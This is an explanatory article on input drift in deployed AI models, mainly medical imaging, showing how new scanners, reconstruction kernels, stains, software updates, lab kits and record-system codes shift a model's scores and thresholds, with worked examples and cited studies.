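# Input drift in AI systems when data sources change

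## What a trained model assumes about its data source

Input drift is a change over time in the distribution of the inputs that a deployed machine-learning model receives. The model stays fixed after training, but the scanners, laboratory kits, software and records that supply its inputs change. Suppose a hospital replaces its mammography scanner. The new machine renders breast tissue with slightly different contrast, and the model that checks the images for cancer now gives the same kind of patient a higher score. No error message appears, because every image has the right format and every score is a valid number. The clinic calls back more women than before, as happened with a breast-screening model after a mammography upgrade in Aberdeen. Drift that comes from how the data are recorded (device, settings, processing), rather than from the people or things recorded, is called acquisition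 shift.

### Scores, thresholds and operating points

A model here is a function whose parameters were fixed during training. Its input is the data on one case, such as the pixels of an image or a row of blood values. It usually outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, that should be higher for cases with the condition (positive cases) than for cases without it (negative cases). To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the model flags every case that scores at or above it. The table shows an invented test on 1,000 people with the threshold at 0.50.

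| | Score 0.50 or above | Score below 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Disease absent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Raising the threshold generally lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. An operating point is a threshold together with the sensitivity and specificity it gives, and the right one depends on the model's use. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) note in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that a system for sorting urgent cases needs near-perfect sensitivity and can tolerate low specificity, whereas a system used as a second reader in breast screening should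 perform much like a human reader. Some developers choose the threshold at which sensitivity and specificity are equal. Others maximise Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.70 in the table).

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without relying on a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity as the threshold varies across all possible values. The area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ordering.

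### The marks a device leaves

Training adjusts the parameters until the model's scores match the known answers in the training data as closely as possible. The model estimates P(Y∣X), the probability of the label Y given the input X. Training does not distinguish features of the tissue from effects of the scanner. If a noise pattern or an intensity scale helps predict the answer in the training set, training favours a model that uses it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call such rules shortcuts, which do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

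The marks a device leaves in data are easy to find. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) shrank brain MRI scans from six research sites to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) and fitted a simple classifier to identify the site. It scored 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same images gave 0.33 for the person's sex. Untrained networks with random weights preserved site information about as well as a network pretrained on roughly 41,000 brain scans, so the mark was in the data before any training. Site differences combine the effects of the scanner, its settings and the people each centre recruited. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis made little difference, but head movement and other unrecorded factors could still contribute.

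Ordinary photographs have the same property. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 general-purpose image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They collected 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same object or scene taken with a modern smartphone and with an older digital camera, and used the encoders to search for each photograph's match. An encoder with a near-perfect hit rate could drop below 85% when the non-matching photographs came from the same type of camera as the query.

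*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that being able to recover the scanner from a model's internal numbers does not prove that the model relies on it. Reliance becomes a danger when the device and the answer are correlated in the training data. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) used 460 liver MRI examinations from a Philips scanner and two Siemens scanners, the Skyra and the Aera. Cirrhosis accounted for 38% of the examinations on the Philips, 61% on the Skyra and 52% on the Aera, so the scanner alone was a clue to the diagnosis.

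The researchers' software also contained a mistake. For some image orientations, it cropped a region that missed the liver, and 189 measurements defaulted to zero. On the Philips and the Skyra, 74 of the 93 affected examinations came from patients with cirrhosis, so a model trained on those two machines could learn to associate zeros with cirrhosis. On the Aera, none of the 22 affected examinations came from a patient with cirrhosis, and the model's AUC there was 0.171, far worse than guessing. When the training data included Aera cases, the same method reached a respectable 0.726 on the Aera, which hid the fault. That AUC fell to 0.568 after the researchers fixed the software.

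Good results on familiar devices also don't show how well a model will perform on an unfamiliar one. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. Their AUCs varied significantly more on 287 cases from a camera type absent from training than on the 3,712 cases of the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probability and observed frequency) on all four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. The developers could not have used the familiar data to decide which of the two to install. A measured accuracy thus holds for the model's tested conditions, which are the devices, software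 versions, settings and populations used in the measurement.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Data can depart from the tested conditions in several ways. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) sorts them by what causes what, using three variables. Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. X is the image, an imperfect measurement of Z. Y is the label that the model should predict.

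The place of the label (Y) in the causal order depends on the task. If the label comes from a biopsy, the disease shapes the anatomy (Z), which shapes the image (X), so the order is Y → Z → X. Castro and colleagues call this an anticausal task, because the model infers a cause from its effect. If radiologists outline a tumour on the image, the label depends on the image (Z → X → Y), and the task is causal. A task is causal if digitally editing the image before labelling could have changed the label. Such an edit might change a drawn outline, but it would not change a pathology result.

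The joint distribution of the three variables then splits into factors:

Anticausal task: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) · P(Z∣Y) · P(X∣Z)

Causal task: P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) · P(X∣Z) · P(Y∣X)

Any factor can change while the others stay the same. P(X∣Z), the way a given anatomy turns into an image, appears in both lines, so there are five distinct shifts.

| Shift | What changes | Example | General term |
|---|---|---|---|
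| Acquisition | P(X∣Z), in either kind of task | A 1.5-tesla MRI scanner takes the place of a 3-tesla one | Domain shift |
| Population | P(Z), in causal tasks | The clinic's patients are younger than those in the training data | Covariate shift |
| Annotation | P(Y∣X), in causal tasks | A second hospital outlines tumours by a different policy | Concept shift |
| Prevalence | P(Y), in anticausal tasks | An outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease | Target shift, label shift or prior probability shift |
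| Manifestation | P(Z∣Y), in anticausal tasks | A new variant of a virus damages a different part of the lung | Conditional shift |

Data can change in several ways at once. Castro and colleagues describe a model developed on 3-tesla research scans of mostly older patients, then used clinically on conventional 1.5-tesla machines. Both the images and the patients differ from those the developers tested the model on.

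Different shifts can also have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose that in the 1,000-person example the number of people with the disease doubles to 200 while the scanner stays the same. P(X∣Y) has not changed, so sensitivity remains 80% and specificity 90%, but the model now flags 160 + 80 = 240 people instead of 170. A new scanner that raised all the scores could also produce 240. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn of this ambiguity in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), because a correction designed for a change in prevalence can do damage when the images have changed instead.

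### Covariate shift and concept drift

The general machine-learning vocabulary is older and has no separate variable for the anatomy. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y∣X), the relation between input and correct answer, stays the same. Concept drift, or concept shift, means that the relation changes, as when new clinical guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same test results. These terms have never been used consistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some require P(Y∣X) to stay constant while another requires it to change.

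Researchers disagree about where acquisition shift belongs in this scheme. Roschewitz and colleagues class it as covariate shift, and so does *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for survival prediction from CT scans. Castro and colleagues equate it with domain shift, in which the device transforms an ideal input before the model receives it, and reserve covariate shift for changes in the population.

Suppose a model detects tumours from one number, the brightness of a spot on the image. On the old scanner, tumours measure about 140 and healthy tissue about 120. The new scanner makes everything 20 units brighter, so a reading of 140 now usually means healthy tissue. Because the correct answer for the same input has changed, this is not covariate shift in the strict sense. Although the definition of a tumour is the same, the change of scanner would count as concept shift under the definition that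 Moreno-Torres and colleagues give for tasks where the disease causes the findings (P(X∣Y) changes, P(Y) does not).

The looser usage is partly defensible. Real images contain so many traces of their scanner that two machines may never produce the same image. If so, a single rule could in principle be right for both, and the model has just had no examples to teach it the part that applies to the new machine. "Acquisition shift" is still the safer term because it does not assume that the relation between input and answer stays the same.

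### A stable AUC with a broken threshold

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when the model's decisions become much worse. For example, if a new scanner adds 0.10 to the scores of all eight patients in a test set, their order and the AUC don't change, but any patient who scored between 0.40 and 0.50 is now above the decision threshold of 0.50.

| | Scores, disease absent | Scores, disease present | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
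|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scanner | 0.10, 0.25, 0.42, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 | 14/16 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| New scanner | 0.20, 0.35, 0.52, 0.68 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 | 14/16 | 4/4 | 2/4 |

There are 16 ways to pair a patient who has the disease with one who does not, and the patient with the disease scores higher in 14 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.875. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the order within any pair, so the AUC stays the same, as it would under any other transformation that preserves the order. But the threshold hasn't moved with the scores, so a cut-off of 0.50 on the new scanner is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.40 on the old one. Here, the model finds one more case and raises one more false alarm. If the new scanner had subtracted 0.10 instead, the model would have missed two of the four patients with the disease, and the AUC would still have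 been 0.875.

Roschewitz and colleagues measured this effect in breast screening. They set a threshold on 3,221 cases from Hologic scanners, at the point where sensitivity equals specificity, and applied it to images from three other makes. The AUC carried over to all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity did not. On an IMS Giotto scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.295. Mapping the scores back onto the reference scale, without retraining the model, raised it to 0.651, so the model's ranking of cases was still mostly sound. The same correction barely changed the index on the Siemens and GE machines (0.599 to 0.594 and 0.644 to 0.640). The balance had been off there too, but a gain in one rate can cancel a loss in the other when the index adds them together.

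The pattern extends beyond scanners. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI interpretation of radiology images, compares training on imbalanced and balanced data. The average AUC was 79.69% with one and 79.04% with the other, but accuracy on positive cases changed by a median of 51.2 percentage points per disease. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of acute kidney injury models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients about equally well, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates.

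A constant added to every score is the mildest case. A real device may alter the appearance of some kinds of tissue more than others, which also makes the ranking of patients less accurate. In the liver study by Pritha and colleagues, a neural network correctly ordered 75% of patient pairs from the same scanner by disease stage when its training data included that scanner, and 65% when it did not. The default threshold of 0.5 transferred less well than the ranking. On each unfamiliar scanner, the network's accuracy for cirrhosis at that threshold was no better than calling every patient free of cirrhosis, which would be correct for 39% of patients on the Skyra scanner. Tuning the threshold on labelled Skyra cases raised the network's accuracy there to 74%.

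## How scanners, settings and image software alter a model's input

A medical image passes through several stages before a model receives it. In a CT scanner, X-rays cross the patient from many angles and a detector measures how much radiation gets through. Software turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sections. Other programs then adjust the contrast, compress the files and resize the images. Every stage has settings, and a hospital can change them by buying a new machine, adopting a new protocol or accepting a routine update. A model may tolerate changes at one stage but not at another.

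### Radiation dose and noise

A detector registers a limited number of X-ray photons, and that number varies by chance. At a lower dose, fewer photons arrive, so the chance variation is larger relative to the signal and the image looks grainier. The standard deviation of the noise is roughly proportional to 1/√dose, so halving the dose gives about 1.4 times as much noise and quartering it gives twice as much. Because the errors average out to zero, a large structure keeps its average brightness, but a small one may disappear into the grain.

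Soliman (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran a public model for finding lung nodules on 21 chest CT scans. A lung nodule is a small rounded spot that may be an early cancer, though most are harmless. The scans contained 126 nodules that at least three of four radiologists had marked, and the model found 57 of them (45.2%) on the original images. With added noise that imitated two lower radiation doses, it found 52 and 53. The loss was small, but so was the sample, and the model had missed more than half the nodules even on the original images.

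### Slice thickness

Thicker slices reduced detection more in the same experiment. Soliman averaged neighbouring slices to imitate thicker ones. The model found 52 nodules at 3 mm but 33 (26.2%) at 5 mm, and 5 mm remained the worst condition at every confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Unlike noise, averaging changes a nodule's expected brightness. A slice shows the mean of everything within its thickness, so a small nodule blends with the air-filled lung above and below it, which radiologists call the partial volume effect.

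CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units (HU), a physical scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Suppose a solid nodule 3 mm tall measures +100 HU and the lung around it measures −850 HU. If the nodule lies wholly inside a 5 mm slice, the reading at its centre is (3 × 100 − 2 × 850) / 5 = −280 HU. If the boundary between two slices cuts it in half, each slice contains 1.5 mm of nodule, and the reading is (1.5 × 100 − 3.5 × 850) / 5 = −565 HU. The same nodule can therefore look fairly dense or faint depending on where the slices fall. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) examines how much this chance alignment affects AI detection, which earlier research had not measured.

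Smaller differences in slice thickness may not matter. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules* (2025), Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues ran a commercial lung-screening program on scans of 300 people in Tianjin, China. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of them had a solid or partly solid nodule large enough to count, and identified the nodule that would determine each person's follow-up. The program found 97 of these nodules on 1 mm slices and 93 on 2 mm slices, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study did not include thicker slices.

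### Reconstruction kernels

A reconstruction kernel is a filter that the scanner's software applies while it computes the slices. It controls how strongly the image shows rapid changes in brightness. A soft kernel smooths these changes, which reduces noise but blurs edges, while a sharp kernel amplifies them, which makes both edges and noise more visible. The software can produce both versions from one scan by processing the same raw measurements twice.

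In *A comparative analysis of image harmonization techniques*, Yadav, Welland and colleagues (2025) tested which properties of an image stay stable when these settings change. They rebuilt 100 chest scans with three kernels at three doses (full, 25% and 10%, with the lower two simulated) and calculated 18 brightness features and 68 texture features for each version. They then compared each version with a reference version, using a coefficient that equals 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.972 for the brightness features and 0.500 for the texture features. A model that relies on fine texture is therefore more vulnerable to changes in these settings than one that relies on average density.

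In the Tianjin scans, the kernel mattered far more than slice thickness. Mao and colleagues compared a medium-soft kernel with a sharp one, both at 1 mm. With the sharp kernel, the program still found 91 of the 111 nodules but often misclassified them. When the program and the radiologists identified the same main nodule, its classification matched theirs in 50 of 57 cases with the medium-soft kernel and 11 of 62 with the sharp one. In 46 of those 62 cases, the program labelled a solid, uncalcified nodule as calcified. Calcification usually indicates a harmless nodule, so the program excludes calcified nodules when determining whether a scan needs attention. Its sensitivity for scans that needed attention was 77.5% with the medium-soft kernel and 31.5% with the sharp one.

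With a soft kernel, tested at 2 mm, the program made the opposite mistake, labelling solid nodules as nonsolid (hazy) in 16 of 53 cases. These mistakes may occur because sharpening raises a small nodule's brightness towards that of calcium and smoothing lowers it towards haze, although the study did not test this. The radiologists had judged nodule type on images made with the medium-soft kernel, which favours agreement with the program at that setting.

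### One nodule, two measured sizes

The reconstruction kernel can change a model's measurement of a nodule's size. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared pairs of CT images from the US National Lung Screening Trial. The images in each pair came from the same raw scan and differed only in kernel, one soft (B30f) and one sharp (B80f). A nodule-finding model with fixed parameters located 155 nodules in both versions and measured their diameters. The two diameters differed by an average of 0.27 mm, and 8 of the 155 nodules (5.2%) moved into a different Fleischner size category.

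The Fleischner Society, a group of chest-imaging specialists, publishes guidelines for managing nodules found on CT. Most patients with a solid nodule under 6 mm need no routine follow-up. For solid nodules between 6 and 8 mm, the usual advice is another scan some months later, and above 8 mm doctors consider an earlier scan or further tests such as a biopsy. A patient whose nodule measures 5.8 mm with one kernel and 6.3 mm with the other would get different advice from the same scan.

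An average change of 0.27 mm is less than the ordinary variation between repeat scans, which Soliman puts at 0.41 mm. In a larger group of 367 nodules from 110 patients, Soliman counted a change of category only if the diameter had shifted by more than 0.41 mm. Even so, 12% of nodules between 6 and 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%), compared with 5.9% of nodules of 3 to 6 mm and none above 10 mm. The risk is thus concentrated in nodules close to a category boundary, and can lead to too much follow-up or too little.

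The model's confidence that it had found a nodule did not differ significantly between the kernels (p = 0.22). However, this comparison includes only nodules that the model found with both kernels, so it leaves out any that the model missed with one. The Tianjin figures of 97 and 91 nodules out of 111 do not have that restriction, and they also suggest that the kernel has little effect on detection.

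Soliman then simulated changes to one property at a time on about 180 other scans. Adding noise lowered the model's confidence, mainly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect the measured diameters. Simulating a different kernel changed the diameters but not the confidence. The model still rarely missed nodules outright, so the drop in confidence is a warning sign, and Soliman does not present it as a measured loss of sensitivity.

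The two kinds of failure are probably less clearly separated in a hospital than in the simulation. A real change from a soft to a sharp kernel raised the power of high-frequency noise about fivefold, so it altered noise and sharpness together. The simulated kernel also didn't match the size of the real one's effects. It shifted diameters by about 1 mm, compared with 0.27 mm for the real one, but changed the image's fine texture only about an eighth as much. Soliman tested a single model, mostly on solid nodules, and expects hazy ones to be more fragile.

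### What the file header misses

A change of kernel may show up in the DICOM header, the set of data fields stored with every medical image, because its ConvolutionKernel field names the kernel. Soliman checked this field on scans of a phantom, an artificial object made for testing scanners. Some of the images came from filtered back-projection, which computes the slices in one pass, and others from iterative reconstruction, which repeatedly refines an estimate to reduce noise. The field contained "STANDARD" for both.

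The pixels did distinguish them. Soliman calculated four numbers from patches of tissue in each image and called the result an acquisition fingerprint.

| Feature | What it measures | Expected effect of a sharper kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Spread of the pixel values within a patch | Rises |
| Gradient sharpness | How steeply brightness changes from point to point | Rises |
| High/low-frequency ratio | Amount of fine detail relative to broad shapes | Rises |
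| Neighbour correlation | How closely adjacent pixels resemble each other | Falls |

A classifier that received only these four numbers separated soft from sharp kernels on real scans with a patient-level AUC of about 0.95. On the phantom, it separated filtered back-projection from iterative reconstruction with an AUC of 0.91 at the mildest iterative setting and 0.99 at the strongest. Soliman showed that this information can be missing from the header for the reconstruction method, but the soft and sharp kernels in the lung scans have different names, so the header can be used to tell them apart.

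The effect of the kernel also looks similar across makes of scanner. Soliman collected soft and sharp images of 737 nodules from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba machines, and measured how the nodule-finding model's internal features changed between the two versions. The features shifted in nearly the same direction for all four makes, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. A classifier trained to recognise the kernel on three makes did so on the fourth with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98, matching classifiers trained on that make. Soliman had expected each manufacturer's kernels to behave differently. So far the result has been shown only for the internal features of one model, and nobody has confirmed it for the four-number fingerprint.

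### Contrast and edge processing

CT scanners share the Hounsfield scale, but ordinary X-ray machines have no common scale of brightness. The raw image from the detector is hard to read, so the manufacturer's software reworks it. *Quality Enhancement of Radiographic X-ray Images by Interpretable Mapping* (Yang, 2025) describes the conventional process, in which the software divides the image into regions, analyses their brightness and applies look-up tables that replace each raw value with a new one. It adjusts both individual regions and the whole image. Many systems also exaggerate edges to make fine structures easier to see. The presets do not adapt to the individual image, so users usually tune the result by hand. The pixels a model receives can therefore depend on the manufacturer, the software version and the user.

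In *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how much brightness alone can affect a model's performance. They trained a network to sort mammograms from one type of scanner (the Selenia) into four classes of breast density, then tested it on images from another (the Senograph). When they scaled the Senograph images by their full range of pixel values, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. When they instead clipped them to the display window, the range of values that a viewer shows between black and white, the AUC was 0.80.

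A fitted tone curve raised it further, to 0.89. The curve repeatedly applies the formula

I′ = I + αI(1 − I)

where I is a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1 and a small network chooses α for each image. Black and white stay where they are and the greys between them shift. With α = 0.5, for example, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.625. The curve treats all pixels of equal brightness alike, so it cannot redraw any local structure. Its success suggests that most of the difference between the two machines lay in overall contrast. The researchers did fit the curve with labelled Senograph images, however, so 0.89 is not what a model would achieve on a machine it had never encountered.

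In the same paper's pneumonia example, a classifier raised more false alarms on images from a second scanner type. On chest X-rays resembling its training images, its sensitivity was 74.4%, and 75.4% of the people it flagged had pneumonia. On images from the second scanner type, sensitivity was 97.0%, but only 55.3% of those flagged had pneumonia. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people in the test, that is roughly 78 false alarms per 100 healthy people, up from about 24. The two groups contained different patients, which may account for part of the gap.

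### Compression and resizing

Ordinary file handling can alter the pixels after scanning. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and rounds off their fine detail, more coarsely at lower quality settings. It can also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, a review of research on cell samples, notes that many developers cut patches out of a slide scanner's own file format and save them as JPEG or PNG. The artefacts in JPEG patches depend on the quality setting.

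Resizing also changes a model's input. Most image models accept a fixed number of pixels, so software shrinks or enlarges each image first. If it halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, a single bright pixel of 200 on a background of 100 becomes 125 and loses three quarters of its contrast. Another interpolation method would give a different value, so replacing an image-processing library can change the input even if every scanner setting stays the same.

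In a study of general-purpose image encoders, Ramos and colleagues recompressed photographs at three JPEG qualities and two colour resolutions, and also halved and doubled their size, to look for traces of the processing in the encoders' output. There are few measurements of how much accuracy medical models lose when images are processed in these ways.

### Stained tissue and slide scanners

Before imaging tissue, a pathology laboratory cuts it into thin sections and stains them, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colour cell nuclei blue-purple and the surrounding material pink. A scanner then photographs the glass slide at high magnification. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) lists optics, focus, compression and colour processing as factors that can alter a model's features even when the slide is the same.

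*Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* describes three scanners. One produced warm tones and showed the darkest stain for a cancer protein, but its pixels tended to saturate where the stain was strong. The second had cold tones and a weaker stain signal, and the third had neutral colours with more background noise. Saturation is the most serious of these differences because no later correction can restore the distinctions between pixels that have reached their limit.

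Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five devices. They tested 14 feature extractors, mostly foundation models, which are large networks that are pretrained on many tissue images and supply features to smaller classifiers. AUCs for tumour grade and three routine biomarkers were broadly similar on all five devices, but decisions about individual patients were less stable. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on model and task. Predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners.

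Larger or newer networks were not protected from scanner differences, and the networks with the steadiest features were not the most accurate. Two of the five scanners were the same Hamamatsu model, and nearly every network treated their images as interchangeable. Replacing a scanner with one of the same model therefore appears much safer than switching to a different model, although one network, Virchow, distinguished even these two scanners.

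Researchers have not settled whether the stain or the scanner matters more. For *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 30 adjacent sections from each of 14 tumours, sent them to 30 British hospital laboratories for routine staining and digitised the results on three scanners. The colours grouped mainly by scanner and much less by laboratory. In the two foundation models the researchers examined most closely, features grouped by tumour type. In one of them, features also split by scanner within each type.

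*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) suggests the opposite. Its data cover 13 staining protocols and seven scanners. Seven foundation models were given small patches of tissue and tested on finding the matching patch among 256 candidates from another scanner or another stain. They succeeded 75% to 98% of the time across scanners, but only 56% to 83% across stains. Part of that gap arises because each stain required a separate, adjacent tissue section with slightly different cells. The 13 protocols may also differ more from one another than the staining routines of 30 hospitals in one health service.

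Accuracy can still fall sharply when slides are stained at different laboratories. Chai and colleagues trained classifiers on slides stained at one hospital, then tested them on slides from 74 institutions, all digitised on the same make of scanner. Average accuracy across the 14 tumour types fell from 93.2% to 86.9% for one of the most stable models, and from 82.1% to 46.6% for a conventional network. The patients also differed, so staining is not the only possible cause. However, adding 121 slides from the outside laboratories to the training data improved most of the models, which suggests that unfamiliar appearance was a large part of the problem.

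The effect of staining changes also depends on the model's task. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, researchers restained 39 weakly stained sections, and a model that outlines tumours performed about as well as before on all but one. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) examined many models that predict a genetic feature of tumours and found that their tolerance of staining variation differed widely. More accurate models were, if anything, slightly less tolerant.

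### Differences between MRI, X-ray and CT

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to compare types of imaging. They split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer. They trained a separate network on each group and tested it on both, repeating the procedure ten times. The table gives the change in average AUC when a network was tested on the other group instead of its own.

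| Imaging | Task | Change in AUC (training group in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | Prostate tumour | −0.286 (Siemens), −0.035 (other makes) |
| MRI | Breast cancer stage | −0.072 (GE), +0.005 (Siemens) |
| X-ray | Enlarged heart | −0.018 and −0.116 (two anonymised makes) |
| CT | Kidney tumour | −0.056 (makes other than Siemens) |
| CT | Malignant lung nodule | −0.032 (GE), −0.048 (other makes) |
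| CT | Head and neck tumour | −0.018 (GE), −0.015 (other makes) |
| CT | Virus status of throat cancer | +0.002 (GE), +0.013 (Toshiba) |

The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and about −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that standardisation explains the differences. An MRI operator can vary the echo time, repetition time and flip angle, each of which directly changes the contrast between tissues. Two tissues may look very different under one combination and almost alike under another. X-ray images depend on the energy and angle of the beam. CT settings such as dose and slice thickness also vary, but the researchers consider them much more uniform between sites.

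The explanation is reasonable, but the ranking rests on few cases. The MRI average is large mostly because of the Siemens-trained prostate network, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505. The other three MRI changes average −0.034, close to the CT figure. The X-ray figure comes from a single dataset. In each comparison, the two manufacturers' scanners were also used on different patients, and the results often varied more between repetitions than between manufacturers.

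CT settings can still harm a model's performance even when the average loss for CT is small. Each manufacturer group can contain a mixture of kernels and slice thicknesses, so a network may already have learned to handle several of them. The AUC also would not reveal a shifted threshold or a wrong diameter. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* cites a systematic review by Khan and colleagues that attributes AUC reductions of 10–20% to kernel, dose and slice thickness.

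### An ultrasound software update

A manufacturer's software update can change a model's input even when the hospital keeps the same machine. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied such an update in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*. The software was for shear wave elastography, an ultrasound technique that sends a wave through a breast lump and measures the wave's speed. The wave travels faster through stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiffer than harmless lumps. The new software could register a wider range of speeds and was better at displaying very stiff and very small lumps.

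The researchers developed four models on 1,288 patients from an international multi-centre study, all measured with the original software. They tested the models on 385 patients from a single centre, 124 of whom had cancer. A physician had measured the same lumps in these patients with both the original and the updated software. The average first reading was 2.95 metres per second with the original software and 4.80 with the update.

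| Model | AUC, original software | AUC, updated software | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty | 0.902 | 0.941 | < 0.001 |
| XGBoost (combined decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 | < 0.001 |
| MARS (regression with jointed line segments) | 0.894 | 0.847 | 0.045 |

The fourth model, a support vector machine, gave poorly calibrated probabilities. Two of the other three ranked patients better after the update, although their developers had never trained them on readings from the new software. The software seems to have helped them by separating cancers from harmless lumps more clearly, whereas the mammography upgrade in Aberdeen had raised a model's recall rate.

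MARS used the same kinds of measurement but got worse. Cai and colleagues point to the structure of the models, noting that a simple linear model tends to generalise well. A curve made of jointed segments can slope the wrong way for readings beyond those it was fitted to. This would be consistent with the result, but the study did not examine it. The evidence for the decline in MARS is also weaker than that for the two improvements. All the machines came from one vendor.

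The new software's gains in AUC came with higher net benefit at many decision thresholds, but not all. Net benefit is the number of cancers a model catches minus a weighted count of its false alarms. It was higher with the new software at thresholds from 0.19 to 0.61 and from 0.67 to 0.89 for logistic regression, and from 0.14 to 0.71 for XGBoost. The researchers report no such advantage at lower thresholds, which a clinic would choose if it preferred an unnecessary biopsy to a missed cancer.

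## Laboratory kits, record systems and data pipelines as sources of drift

In the ultrasound example, a software update changed a numerical measurement, the speed of a wave through a breast lump. Many models receive only numbers, codes and text, such as blood results, diagnoses or customer records, and their inputs can drift in the same way.

### A new blood-test kit

Clalit Health Services, a healthcare organisation in Israel, uses a model to decide which chronically ill patients its nurses should contact first. The model combines many decision trees to estimate each patient's chance of being admitted to hospital within a year. Its 48 features include diagnoses, medications and laboratory values. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to one feature, the patient's last result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells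 release into the blood.

Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from 2018 and tested it on data from 2019. In March 2023 it switched all LDH testing to a new kit. Software that monitored the model's features raised an alert about the LDH values in mid-2023, and an investigation traced the change to the kit, which makes this an example of acquisition shift in numerical data.

The switch happened at one moment, but the LDH values went on drifting away from the training data for 18 months. The likely reason is that the feature holds each patient's last value. Someone who had a test in January 2023 keeps a result from the old kit until the next test, which may be a year away. If w is the share of patients with a result from the new kit, the model receives a mixture of two distributions:

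P(x) = (1 − w) · P_old(x) + w · P_new(x)

Suppose that a random 8% of patients have an LDH test each month. After n months, w = 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which is 22% after three months and 78% after 18. In practice, doctors test sicker patients more often, so those patients probably get new-kit values first, and for a while, which kit was used is a clue to how ill a patient is.

To estimate the effect on predictions, the researchers ran the model retrospectively every three months from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the absolute risk scores of nearly 10% of patients would have changed by more than 0.1 percentage points, and those of about 1% by more than 1 percentage point. Noori and colleagues describe such errors as potentially clinically meaningful. That seems overstated for this feature, since a change of 0.1 percentage points would alter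 few patients' places in the nurses' queue. But the case still matters because, as they point out, the same drift in a more important feature could have had a larger effect.

### A record system with new codes

Replacing a hospital's record system can change every feature on the same day. In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced the CareVue system in its intensive care units with MetaVision. Nurses went on measuring the same things, but the database stored them under new codes. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045, so a model that read it only from item 211 would have received no heart rates from the new system.

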